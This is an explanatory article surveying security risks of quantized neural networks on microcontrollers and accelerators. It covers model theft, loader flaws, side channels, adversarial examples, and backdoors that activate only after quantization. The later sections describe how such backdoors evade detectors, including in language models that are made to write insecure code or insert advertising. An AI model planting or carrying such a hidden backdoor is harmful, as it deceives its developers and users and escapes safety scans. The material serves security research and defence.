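# Security risks of quantized neural networks on microcontrollers, and physical attacks on AI accelerators

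## Quantized networks on small chips and what an attacker can reach

A quantized neural network stores and computes with small integers, usually eight bits long, instead of the floating-point values an ordinary network uses. This makes the network about four times smaller, which in many cases is small enough for a microcontroller. A microcontroller is a cheap chip with a processor, flash memory and working memory in one package, often without an operating system. Engineers call machine learning on these chips TinyML. It runs in doorbells that detect people, parking monitors, wearable health monitors and factory sensors.

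Anyone who buys one of these products physically possesses the whole network, and can open the case, attach instruments and take as long as they like. Larger chips for neural-network arithmetic, from small plug-in modules to the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres, are mostly better protected, but researchers have attacked them too, through their emissions, power supply, memory and supply chain.

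### Weights, layers and eight-bit numbers

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums on after a simple adjustment, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. The first layer's input might be the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, such as "person" and "no person". During training, a program runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights to make the scores more accurate. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the values passed between layers (the activations) change with every input. The structure and the weights together determine everything the network computes, so anyone who obtains both can reproduce the network.

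During training, each weight is usually stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, a format that covers magnitudes from roughly 10^-38 to 10^38. A trained network needs far less range. A signed eight-bit integer has only 256 possible values, from −128 to 127. In *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*, Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025) estimate that multiplying eight-bit integers takes about a twentieth of the energy of multiplying 32-bit floating-point numbers, and adding them about a thirtieth. The network keeps most of its accuracy because trained networks contain a good deal of redundancy.

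Two constants link the stored integer to the real number it stands for. The scale S is the size of one step, and the zero point Z is the integer that represents zero. For a real weight r, the stored integer q is

q = round(r / S) + Z

Suppose the weights in one layer run from −1.00 to 1.55. That range is 2.55 wide, and 256 integers have 255 steps between them, so S = 2.55 / 255 = 0.01. The lowest weight should map to the lowest integer, −128. Since −1.00 / 0.01 = −100, the zero point has to be −28.

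Dividing a weight of 0.4237 by the scale, 0.01, gives 42.37, which rounds to 42. Adding the zero point, −28, gives 14, which the chip stores in one byte. To recover an approximate weight, the software reverses the steps and computes S × (q − Z) = 0.01 × (14 + 28) = 0.42. Rounding has changed the weight by 0.0037, and it can't change any weight inside the range by more than half a step, 0.005.

The quantizer clamps a weight outside the range to the nearest end, so a weight of 2.00 in this layer would come back as 1.55. Widening the range avoids the clamping but makes every step coarser. If a single stray weight raised the top of the range to 24.50, the scale would grow to 0.1, and 0.4237 would come back as 0.4. Choosing the range, which engineers call calibration, is a compromise between a few large errors and many small ones.

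An attacker guessing an 8-bit weight has 256 candidates instead of the roughly four billion bit patterns of a 32-bit weight. The number format also limits how much one flipped bit can change a weight.

### From training to flash memory

Developers train the network on a workstation or server, using a toolkit such as TensorFlow or PyTorch. A converter then quantizes the network and writes it to a file. For TensorFlow, this is a .tflite file. *Model-less Is the Best Model* (2024) describes it as containing the weights and a graph that records the layers and how they connect. TensorFlow publishes the format, so anyone with the file can convert it to readable text.

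Most microcontrollers have no file system to store such a file in, so developers convert it into a C source array and compile that into the device's program, as *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (2020) describes. The program, including the model, goes into the chip's flash memory. The file format lets software read the model in place without unpacking it first.

When the device starts, an interpreter reads the graph and calculates how much working memory the activations will need. *TinySeg* (2024) describes how the TensorFlow interpreter saves memory by letting activations share the same space if the network never needs them at the same time. They are stored in the arena, a block of memory whose size the developer fixes in advance. If the peak demand exceeds the arena's size, the model does not run. Otherwise the device takes a reading from its sensor, runs the layers in order and reports the answer,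 perhaps by raising the voltage on one pin or sending a short radio message.

No step in this chain keeps the model secret by default. The model is stored as plain data in a documented format, and every unit of the product carries the same copy.

### What the chip lacks

*TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares typical microcontroller boards with larger devices. One of the boards has 340 kilobytes of working memory, 1 megabyte of storage and a 216 MHz clock, while a Samsung Galaxy S24 phone has 8 gigabytes of memory, 512 gigabytes of storage and a 3.2 GHz clock. The survey's text puts the gap in resources at two to three orders of magnitude, but the memory figures in its table give about four. The gap between a microcontroller board and a server is even larger.

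Microcontrollers differ from servers more in memory protection than in speed. A server's operating system gives each program its own region of memory, and the processor stops one program from touching another's. On a microcontroller, the interpreter, the radio software and the code that drives the machinery often share a single memory without this protection. Shabir, Torta and colleagues say more generally that small devices get less security support from both the hardware and the operating system. Trusted execution environments are protected areas of a processor that keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. Huckelberry and colleagues left attacks on them out of their survey because many chips of this class do not have one.

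Slimmed-down libraries for TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic, exist for microcontrollers, and products use them. Huckelberry and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they write that robust protocols such as TLS cannot run on these devices. Lu, Chen and Xiang (2025) also seem to overstate the problem in *Artificial intelligence in mitigating security threats*, where they call traditional security software infeasible on devices with less than 512 kilobytes of memory. However, the library and the neural network must share the same few hundred kilobytes, and Huckelberry and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied that trade-off.

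Monitoring is even rarer. A cloud operator can keep logs, notice odd traffic and patch a flaw the same day, but usually nobody is watching a sensor on a wall. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking TinyML* that updating the firmware is difficult or impossible on many embedded systems.

### Flaws in the code that loads a model

An interpreter executes a model file much as a processor executes a program. The file lists how many numbers each layer holds, where its weights begin and which operation comes next. If the interpreter uses this information without checking it, a malformed file can make it read or write memory outside the model's own.

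Such flaws turn up regularly. In the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which lists publicly known software flaws by CVE number, the *CVE-2022-23561* entry describes a crafted TensorFlow Lite model that writes past the end of an array and can, under certain conditions, let an attacker write wherever they choose. MITRE's *CVE-2022-35938* (2022) record describes a flaw in the microcontroller version, in an operation that picks selected entries out of an array. When the sizes don't match, the operation reads outside its memory or crashes, according to NVD's *CVE-2022-35938* entry, which gives no remedy other than the patch.

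PyTorch's counterpart for phones and small devices, ExecuTorch, has had more serious flaws. NVD's *CVE-2025-54951* (2025) entry covers a group of memory errors in its loading code, some of which might let an attacker run their own code. In an assessment dated 12 August 2025, included in GCVE's *CVE-2025-54951* (2025) record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the technical impact as total and exploitation as none, meaning that it knew of no attacks.

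A few months later OSTIF, a fund that arranges security reviews of open-source software, had the firm Trail of Bits examine the same code. *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026) lists 42 findings, eight of them of high severity, from nine engineer-weeks of work. The root problem in 32 of the findings was weak checking of data, most of which came from the model file.

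The most common mistake was integer overflow. To find out how much memory a layer needs, the software multiplies the number of values by the size of each and stores the result in a fixed number of bits. If the product is too large for those bits, it wraps around and starts again from zero. In an eight-bit counter, for example, 64 values of four bytes each should come to 256, but the stored result is 0. The safety check then passes the request because it appears to need no memory, and the layer writes its 64 values over adjacent memory. Real counters are far larger, so only implausibly large sizes overflow them, but a file can specify such sizes. Cygan and colleagues built a file that overwrote adjacent memory this way until the program crashed.

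A server's operating system would normally confine that damage to one program, but on a microcontroller without memory protection, it can reach adjacent memory, which may hold an encryption key or a motor's settings.

The risk from loader flaws depends on how the model reaches the chip. Cygan and colleagues rated one of the flaws as hard to exploit because embedded products usually have the model built into the firmware or fetch it from trusted storage. An attacker who can already rewrite the firmware doesn't need a loader bug. The risk is greater in products that download new models separately, because a forged model file could let an attacker take over the device. The device can prevent most of this risk by checking the file's digital signature before reading anything else in it.

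By the time of the final report in June 2026, the ExecuTorch developers had resolved 37 findings and partly resolved three, including one of high severity. The two left open were minor. The auditors still advise against loading models from untrusted sources, and they are convinced that more serious flaws remain. They had no time to look closely at several hardware back ends, including the one for Ethos-U, Arm's accelerator for microcontrollers, so the code closest to small chips is among the least examined. In the longer term, they recommend writing the next version in a language such as Rust, which halts the program when it tries to access memory out of bounds. *MicroFlow* (2024) presents an interpreter written in Rust for microcontrollers, so this is at least feasible.

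### The same model in the cloud and on a device

Loader flaws are one of several routes of attack. Most of the others require physical access rather than a software bug, and access is the biggest difference between a model on a device and one in a data centre.

| Attacker's move | Model in the cloud | Model on a device |
|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Open to any customer, but the operator can log, limit and block them | Unlimited and offline |
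| Read the model file | Takes a break-in or an insider | Takes a way past the chip's read protection, if the maker switched it on |
| Measure the chip | Takes entry to the building, or software on the same machine | Possible on a workbench |
| Disturb the chip | Takes entry to the building, or software on the same machine | Possible on a workbench, with spare units to break |
| Replace the model | Takes control of the operator's systems | Takes access to the flash memory, or a forged update that the device accepts |

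Querying the network is the mildest of these attacks. The 2026 paper by Huckelberry and colleagues assumes an attacker with temporary physical access who feeds in images through the camera connection and watches a pin for the answer, without reading the firmware. Training an imitation of the network took 50,000 such queries. The camera on their test boards delivers at most 30 frames a second, so 50,000 images would take about half an hour if the network kept pace. A cloud service could notice that many unusual requests and cut the customer off, but few doorbells could detect and block them.

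Reading the model file gives an attacker much more than querying the model does. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) groups the ways to learn a deployed model into queries, side channels and analysis of the software on the device, and rates the last as the most harmful. That ranking makes sense because queries yield an imitation, while the file holds the structure and every weight exactly. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, treat theft of the entire model as the clearest example of a threat that is easier on a device, since physical access or privileged software access is enough to copy it from storage. They add that the converted file can only run the network and lacks the machinery for further training, so a thief who wants to modify the model has to rebuild that part first.

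Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that running a neural network on the device keeps the user's data off the internet and reduces exposure to attacks over the network. This helps users who worry about leaks of their camera footage, but it makes it harder for a company to keep its model secret, because the person holding the device may be the attacker.

Published severity scores can understate the risk of physical attacks. The 2024 survey by Huckelberry and colleagues rates eleven kinds of attack on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale with a maximum of ten. Measuring a chip's emissions scores 4.2, copying its memory 4.6 and disturbing its operation 5.7, all of which are medium. Tampering with model updates scores 7.5, which is high. Much of the difference arises because the scale gives lower scores to attacks that require physical contact. But each score covers a single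 device, and every unit of a product carries the same model, so an attacker can open one unit at home and learn something that applies to all the others.

### Four kinds of physical attack, and larger targets

A side channel leaks information through a chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing rather than its intended output. For example, the current a chip draws depends slightly on the numbers it is processing, so an attacker who measures the current carefully can learn something about those numbers.

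Fault injection means deliberately disturbing a chip so that it computes wrongly. The attacker may use a laser, an electromagnetic pulse, an irregular clock signal or a voltage glitch, which is a very short change in the supply voltage.

Bus tapping means reading, and sometimes altering, the signals on the wires between chips. It works better against servers than microcontrollers because a server's memory sits on separate modules, while most of a microcontroller's traffic stays inside one package.

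Supply-chain tampering means changing a chip, a circuit board or its firmware during design, manufacture or shipping, so the attacker may never need to go near the finished machine.

All four also apply to AI accelerators, which are chips built or mainly used for neural-network arithmetic. Small accelerators, such as Google's Edge TPU and Qualcomm's Hexagon NPU, work at the edge, beside the sensor. According to *Breaking TinyML*, these two run only quantized networks. Small accelerators are also cheap; Molloy (2026), in *From TinyML to Tiny Language Models*, describes a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's single-board computer, that runs a compact language model with a €70 accelerator. Data-centre GPUs, at the other end of the range, have their own large memory and often serve several customers, in turn or at once. Outsiders rarely have physical access to one, so the main threats are a customer who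 shares the machine, an employee of the operator, or the operator itself when a client has sent it secret data.

### How much research there is

Security research on neural networks for microcontrollers started late. In November 2024 the survey *TinyML Security* counted about 347 publications on TinyML models, hardware and software from 2015 to 2023, and nine on security. Even nine overstates the research on protecting TinyML, since many of the security papers use TinyML to protect something else. In 2026 *Breaking TinyML* still described the security aspects of quantization on microcontrollers as largely unexplored.

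The systematic review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, from May 2026, also covers phones and other edge devices. It started with 260 peer-reviewed publications from 2019 to 2025 and kept 61, according to its selection table, although its introduction gives the total as 71. Seventeen of the 61 present attacks and 44 present defences, but the defences don't match the attacks well. Model theft is the subject of about a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers. Roughly a third of the attack papers deal with inputs altered to fool a network, but none of the defence papers do.

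Only two of the seventeen attack papers are about physical attacks. One uses processor cache timing and the other uses the running times of a mobile GPU, so neither involves measuring a chip with an instrument or deliberately causing a fault. This probably reflects the search terms more than a lack of research. The reviewers searched for phrases such as "on-device inference", "mobile AI" and "TinyML", which will miss much of the work by hardware-security researchers, who tend to write about "embedded" networks, "microcontrollers" and "accelerators".

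## Altered inputs that fool quantized models

An attacker who can feed inputs to a network may be able to fool it without learning any of its weights. An adversarial example is an input with a small, calculated change, called a perturbation, that makes a network misclassify it, although a person would still classify it correctly. Random noise of the same size rarely works, so attackers use algorithms to find perturbations that do.

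Several studies have found that quantized networks resist adversarial examples better than the full-precision networks they came from. Much of this resistance exists because some attacks fail on rounded numbers, but attackers can work around the rounding. Quantizing a model to fit a small device therefore doesn't reliably make it more secure.

### How rounding erases or enlarges a change

Suppose a layer stores its activations in steps of 0.1, with a zero point of 0. An activation of 0.52 becomes the integer 5, which stands for 0.5. If the attacker's change to the image raises the activation to 0.54, the chip still stores 5, and the change disappears. If it raises the activation to 0.56, the chip stores 6, which stands for 0.6, so a change of 0.04 has become a change of 0.1.

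*David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) calls this effect quantization shift. Real 8-bit layers usually have finer steps, but a network rounds thousands of activations in every layer, and each rounding can shrink or enlarge a perturbation. Small perturbations tend to disappear, while larger ones can grow.

### Gradients that vanish, explode or point the wrong way

The strongest attacks use the network's gradient. For an image, this is a list that gives, for every pixel, how fast the network's error rises as the pixel gets brighter. The simplest such attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same small amount ε, whichever raises the error:

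x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one and ∇L the gradient of the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and recalculates the gradient before each one.

Rounding turns a smooth function into a staircase, where the gradient is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps. An attacker can instead estimate the slope by trying a slightly higher and a slightly lower value and dividing the difference in output by the distance between them. In the example above, the slope without rounding would be 1. Trying 0.51 and 0.53 gives 0.5 both times, so the estimated slope is 0, which gives the attacker no direction. Trying 0.547 and 0.551 gives 0.5 and 0.6, so the estimate is 0.1 / 0.004 = 25, which is far too large.

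Costa and Pinto measured the share of zero entries in the estimated gradients on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. It was 70% for the full-precision network, 73% for the 16-bit version and 88% for the 8-bit version.

An attacker who has the quantized model can also convert its integers back to floating point and calculate a gradient from them, but this gradient may point in a different direction from the original network's. Costa and Pinto compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. One of their three networks scored 0.99 and the other two 0.00. The zeros are doubtful because the 16-bit CIFAR-10 network also scored 0.00, yet PGD examples made on the full-precision network worked equally well against both versions.

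Researchers call these failures gradient masking. The network stays accurate under attack because the attack can't find a useful direction in which to change the input. Inputs that would fool the network still exist, and a different method may find them.

### Attacking the quantized network directly

Early studies disagreed about whether quantization helps networks resist altered inputs. Costa and Pinto cite work by Lin and colleagues that found quantized networks more vulnerable, and work by Duncan and colleagues that found them more robust. Costa and Pinto attribute much of the confusion to differing quantization schemes, since a network quantized for a GPU can differ greatly from one quantized for a microcontroller.

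Their own study therefore used TensorFlow Lite Micro's scheme throughout. It covered three image networks: one for CIFAR-10, one for detecting whether a person is in the picture (the Visual Wake Words benchmark), and one for recognising diseases of coffee plants. Two researchers ran the experiments separately on identical microcontroller boards. Quantizing to eight bits reduced accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points.

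Of the ten attacks, six were white-box, which need the whole model, two were gray-box, which need the network's score for each class, and two were black-box, which need only its final answer. Costa and Pinto ran the gray-box and black-box attacks directly on the quantized networks. They ran the white-box attacks on the full-precision network, because these need exact gradients, and then tried the resulting images on the quantized versions. The table gives the share of altered CIFAR-10 images that each network still classified correctly.

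| Attack | Full-precision network | 8-bit network, attacked directly | 8-bit network, images made on the full-precision one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (estimates slopes from scores) | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, small limit per pixel | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary (uses only the answer) | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA (uses only the answer) | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepFool (seeks the smallest change) | 6.6% | not run | 78.4% |
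| Carlini–Wagner, small limit per pixel | 0.0% | not run | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack (combines four attacks) | 7.1% | not run | 9.8% |

ZOO had no effect on the 8-bit network, which is what masked gradients would produce. The Square attack, which adds random squares and keeps those that raise the error, did little better. But the two black-box attacks fooled the 8-bit network about as often as the full-precision one.

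They needed larger changes to do it. The Boundary attack's changes were about seven times as large on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, by the usual measure of overall distance between images. Costa and Pinto conclude that quantization moves inputs farther from the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. That may be right, but the Boundary attack starts with a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, so a large remaining distance could also mean that it got stuck. Both black-box attacks failed on the person detector at every precision, so those results don't show whether quantization makes a network harder or easier to fool.

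The attack settings also favoured the quantized networks. Costa and Pinto tuned each attack against the full-precision network and then reused those settings on the quantized networks, whereas a real attacker would tune the attack to the device.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024), from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, reports a similar pattern over a wider range of precisions. The researchers trained networks at precisions from 1 to 16 bits on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ran five attacks on each. They simulated the quantization in floating point and left the first and last layers unquantized. Under FGSM, the full-precision MNIST network classified 34% of the altered images correctly, the 8-bit version 68% and the 1-bit version 85%. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that fools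 the network, succeeded against the CIFAR-10 network almost every time at every precision, but the changes had to be about 40% larger at 8 bits and seven times larger at 1 bit than at full precision.

The Fraunhofer researchers conclude that quantization offers some resistance because it makes adversarial images more distorted and so easier to detect. Their results only partly support this. On the digits, the Boundary attack needed smaller changes to fool the 8-bit network than the full-precision one. Under FGSM on CIFAR-10, the 16-bit network was more robust than the 1-bit network, although it rounds far less. Something other than coarse rounding must explain the CIFAR-10 result, perhaps that they trained every network separately from scratch.

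### Images made on the full-precision network

The last two columns of the table give the clearest evidence of masking. With the Square attack, the 8-bit network still classified 82.3% of images correctly when attacked directly, but only 29.9% when Costa and Pinto made the images on the full-precision network and transferred them. A robust network would have withstood both attacks, so the direct attack must have missed images that fool this one.

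Transfer doesn't always work, however. DeepFool stops as soon as an image crosses the full-precision network's boundary, so a little rounding can push the image back. AutoAttack and the version of Carlini–Wagner that limits the change to each pixel make larger changes overall, and almost all of their images still fooled the quantized networks. AutoAttack cut the accuracy of all three 8-bit networks to below 10%. Costa and Pinto describe transfer to quantized networks as generally poor, which is true of the average attack, but a defender has to worry about the most effective one.

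These attacks require the full-precision model, which normally stays with the developer. An attacker who has copied the quantized model from a device can convert it back to floating point and attack that version instead. Costa and Pinto consider this a transfer attack too.

### A substitute built from queries

An attacker with neither model can use a substitute. Huckelberry and colleagues trained floating-point substitutes on a device's outputs for 50,000 queries, and the CIFAR-10 substitute matched its target on about 83% of images. They then ran FGSM and PGD on the substitute, where the gradients are smooth, and tested the altered images on the 8-bit target.

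The attacks changed no pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range. PGD cut the 8-bit network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.3% to 38.0%, and FGSM cut it to 50.0%. On the person detector, the most effective attack cut accuracy from 86.1% to 73.4%. The detector has only two classes, so an attack has a single decision boundary to cross, and yes-or-no answers provide less information for training the substitute model.

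Huckelberry and colleagues note that the best gray-box attack in Costa and Pinto's study lowered the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only 19.7 points, compared with 47.3 for their own attack. The comparison is loose because the attacks changed the images by very different amounts. It also leaves out the images transferred from the real full-precision network. Those made with AutoAttack cut accuracy to 9.8% with much smaller changes per pixel, so an attacker gains a great deal by having the actual model instead of an imitation.

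They also describe their attack's effectiveness as specific to quantized hardware, but their figures contradict this. The same PGD attack lowered the full-precision network's accuracy by 44.6 points, nearly as much as it lowered the 8-bit network's. Older attacks work better than this one on full-precision networks but mostly fail on quantized ones, so the older attacks' failure is the effect specific to quantization. Rounding to 8 bits gave no protection against an attack that avoids the staircase it creates.

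The queries are practical on real hardware. Huckelberry and colleagues timed 1,000 of them on each of three microcontroller boards and calculated that the slowest board would finish the full set in 3.4 hours. The attacker can then prepare any number of altered images without querying the device again. The quicker version of the Square attack, which needs new queries for every image, would have taken between 9 and 68 hours, depending on the board.

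The attacker still needs suitable images for the queries. The experiment used images from the target's own training set, but someone attacking a commercial doorbell would have to collect similar ones, perhaps from public datasets of people. The lack of physical tests is a bigger limitation. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a sticker on a number plate could hide a car from a parking monitor, but they fed altered images straight into the chip, and Costa and Pinto also used only digital images. A sticker would have to work through a real lens, in changing light and from many angles.

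### Defences that fit on a small chip

The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. It suits microcontrollers because all the extra work happens before the model reaches the chip. Exact gradients can't be computed in TensorFlow Lite Micro's format, so Costa and Pinto retrained the full-precision networks and quantized them afterwards.

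Costa and Pinto tested four training-based defences, counting a defence as successful if accuracy under attack stayed within 20 percentage points of the undefended network's normal accuracy. Whenever a defence protected a full-precision network, it also protected the quantized versions. Two of the four, adversarial training with PGD and a newer variant called Sinkhorn adversarial training, consistently increased the change an attacker needed to make to the input, and this benefit remained after quantization.

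PGD training reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 87.5% to 81.8% for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network and from 91.0% to 78.5% for the person detector, though the coffee network lost only one point. For a doorbell, missing people or falsely detecting them that often may be worse than the attack. None of the four defences stopped attacks from transferring, so an image that fools the retrained full-precision network will usually fool its 8-bit copy.

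Preprocessing defences clean the image before the network receives it. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours and smooths neighbouring pixels, which removes many small perturbations. On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy on AutoAttack's images from 9.8% to 70.6%. On the coffee pictures, accuracy rose only from 9.5% to 14.4%. Those pictures are larger, and when an attack has altered most of the pixels, smoothing a pixel with its neighbours brings in more of the perturbation.

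Feature squeezing can run on a microcontroller if the chip has hardware for signal processing or floating-point arithmetic. The other preprocessing defence, Pixel Defend, rebuilds each image with a second neural network of more than two million parameters, which is too large for these chips. It also worked less well.

The preprocessing results are probably too favourable, because Costa and Pinto made the altered images for networks without the filter and then switched the filter on. An attacker who knows about the filter can include it in the substitute and look for changes that survive it, just as Huckelberry and colleagues found changes that survive rounding.

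Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks*, propose quantization itself as the defence. They gradually reduced a network's weights to three values during training, which shrank it from about 4.5 megabytes to 410 kilobytes, small enough for their target microcontroller. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 80.6% on clean images and 80.8% under both FGSM and PGD attacks. On spoken commands, its accuracy was 94% under attacks that cut a standard benchmark network's accuracy from 89% to about 15%.

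An attack that leaves accuracy unchanged or raises it has probably not worked, and masking is one likely reason. The CIFAR-10 attacks were also weak. Ayaz and colleagues limited the total FGSM or PGD change to each image to 0.6, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over 1,024 grey pixels, that is about a seventh of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The main comparison used only 100 CIFAR-10 images. In a further test on 10,000 images with stronger attacks, the network withstood FGSM and PGD better than an earlier quantization-based defence did.

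Their theoretical argument is weaker still. They claim that the training software automatically penalises networks whose outputs react strongly to small input changes, because it calculates how each layer's output responds to its input. But ordinary training makes the same calculation to adjust the weights, and the calculation doesn't add a penalty. The six attacks they used were all standard, and none was adapted to get around the rounding.

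## Backdoors that appear only after quantization

An attacker who supplies the network can build in mistakes rather than search for ones it already makes. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a network shows only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the network might label any picture with a white square in the corner as "aeroplane".

Developers who download a trained network, or pay someone to train one, can scan it for backdoors. They usually scan the floating-point version before converting it to integers, but researchers have built networks whose backdoor works only after that conversion. The victim completes the attack by converting the network with unmodified official software. The attacker needs no physical access to the device, unlike someone who triggers a backdoor by disturbing the chip or builds a Trojan into the hardware.

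### One weight and its rounding interval

In the earlier example layer, which had a scale of 0.01 and a zero point of −28, the weight 0.4237 became the integer 14. Every other weight between 0.415 and 0.425 also becomes 14, because dividing it by 0.01 gives a number that rounds to 42, and adding the zero point gives 14. The weight can therefore take any value in this interval without changing the integer the chip stores.

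The attacker first trains a network with an ordinary backdoor, which works both before and after conversion. Suppose this leaves the weight at 0.4237. The attacker then trains the floating-point network further on pictures that contain the trigger but have correct labels, so that it unlearns the backdoor. Whenever a weight leaves its interval, the attacker moves it back inside. The example weight might end up at 0.4162. The floating-point network now uses 0.4162, but the converted network still uses 0.42, as it did before the floating-point network unlearned the backdoor.

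Changing one weight by 0.0075 has almost no effect. But a network has millions of weights, and the training finds a combination of small changes that together cancel the backdoor.

The attacker does not change the weights that set the range, because that would change the scale and shift every interval in the layer. Coarse quantization generally helps the attacker, because wider intervals leave more room to hide the backdoor. At four bits, the same layer would have 15 steps instead of 255, and each interval would be 17 times as wide.

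### The attack on TensorFlow Lite

In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Ma, Qiu and colleagues attacked TensorFlow Lite's full-integer conversion, which suits microcontrollers because it stores both weights and activations as integers. They trained three image networks (VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50) on each of three datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 pictures and German traffic signs. The trigger was a small white square.

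Before conversion, at most 1.04% of the pictures with the trigger produced the attacker's answer, about the rate expected from ordinary mistakes. After conversion, between 98.8% and 100% did. On pictures without the trigger, the converted networks' accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of that of clean networks, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the backdoor.

The victim's choice of calibration images did not affect the attack. When Ma and colleagues calibrated a CIFAR-10 network with traffic signs, the trigger still worked every time, because calibration images set the range of the activations and the backdoor is in the weights. The method also worked on PyTorch Mobile, where quantization raised the attack's success rate from 0.7% to 99.5%. Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that no adjustment to its software would fix the problem, because the cause is post-training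 quantization in general.

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues developed a similar attack at about the same time (*Qu-ANTI-zation*, 2021). They trained for a clean floating-point network and a backdoored integer one simultaneously, which Ma and colleagues had tried and found unstable. The table compares how often the trigger worked on CIFAR-10 in the two studies.

| Network | Study | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
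|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Ma and colleagues | 0.8% | 99.4% | not run |
| VGG16 | Hong and colleagues | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |
| ResNet18 | Ma and colleagues | 0.6% | 99.7% | not run |
| ResNet18 | Hong and colleagues | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| MobileNetV2 | Hong and colleagues | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The joint training mostly worked, but it failed on VGG16 at eight bits, the precision that matters most for microcontrollers. Hong and colleagues also showed that an attacker can hide other behaviours this way, such as a loss of accuracy. One of their ResNet18 networks classified 93.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at full precision but only 10% at eight bits, which is no better than guessing.

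Only one attack in this section, the one on TensorFlow Lite, used a standard microcontroller toolchain, and Ma and colleagues ran it entirely on a PC. They imitated the integer arithmetic in floating point because the real integer model took about six seconds per picture. Their networks are also too big for most microcontrollers. ResNet18's roughly 11 million weights take up 11 megabytes at eight bits, while the microcontroller board described earlier has 1 megabyte of storage. Ma and colleagues expect larger networks to be more vulnerable, so a network small enough for that board may be harder to attack. The MobileNetV2 result suggests that compact networks aren't safe, but Hong and colleagues used their own quantization code rather than a commercial converter.

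### What the detectors missed

Ma and colleagues tried four published backdoor detectors, and none of them correctly identified the backdoor at full precision. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every picture to a given class, and treats an unusually small patch as a likely trigger. It found no backdoor in eight of the nine floating-point networks and flagged the ninth for the wrong classes. After conversion, it flagged four of the nine. STRIP distorts each incoming picture heavily and checks whether the network keeps giving the same answer, as it tends to when a trigger is present. It distinguished triggered pictures from clean ones only after conversion. The other two detectors, ABS and MNTD, also missed the backdoor in the converted networks.

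Scanning the converted model is therefore better, but it isn't enough. Ma and colleagues used a trigger that works only on pictures from certain classes. All four detectors missed it after conversion, although it succeeded 97.5% of the time.

Ma and colleagues argue that developers will scan the floating-point version anyway, because detectors are designed for floating-point networks, integer models run slowly on a PC, and a model converted in several ways needs several scans. The last reason matters less to a team with one microcontroller product, which may have only one converted version to scan. Ma and colleagues also say that a .tflite file doesn't include the network's architecture, but its graph of the layers is enough to rebuild a floating-point copy for a detector, though this is tedious.

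Their claim that the floating-point network in principle escapes all detection is too strong. It holds for tests of how that network behaves, but a defender can also quantize the network and compare the two versions. Seo, Park and Park (2026) did this with language models in *ReQOR* and found that quantization changed the calculations in backdoored models more than in clean ones, and that the changes were more concentrated in a few directions.

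### Language models

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to language models. It targeted three quantization methods that people often run on their own computers, one 8-bit and two 4-bit. Once the user has quantized the model, it misbehaves on ordinary requests, without needing a trigger in the input.

The original StarCoder-3b model wrote secure code in 70.5% of tests. The attacked version did so in 82.6% of tests at full precision, so it looked more secure than the original, but in only 2.8% after 8-bit quantization. An attacked version of Gemma-2b mentioned McDonald's in 0.13% of its answers at full precision and 74.5% after 8-bit quantization.

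In these methods, the largest weight in each block sets the scale, so a few large weights widen the interval for all the others. Egashira and colleagues found that Phi-2, which has more large weights than StarCoder-1b, had intervals almost twice as wide. Phi-2's secure-code score fell by up to 80 points after quantization, compared with 56 for StarCoder-1b.

GGUF is a widely used file format for running language models on home computers. Its most popular quantization methods choose the scale by trial and adjustment over a whole group of weights, so an attacker can't calculate exact intervals. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) estimated them cautiously. They let each weight move only between its original value and its rounded value, and they froze the weights that most affect the scale. About 80% of the integers stayed the same, which was enough for the attack to work.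 On Llama 3.1-8B, the share of secure code fell from 100% at full precision to 19% at six bits, and a single model could carry the attack for nine GGUF variants.

Most GGUF users rely on volunteers, who convert popular models and upload the results. The 2025 study found more than 70,000 models in these formats on the sharing site Hugging Face. A volunteer can therefore activate a backdoor unknowingly by converting a model, then pass it on to people who have never seen the original.

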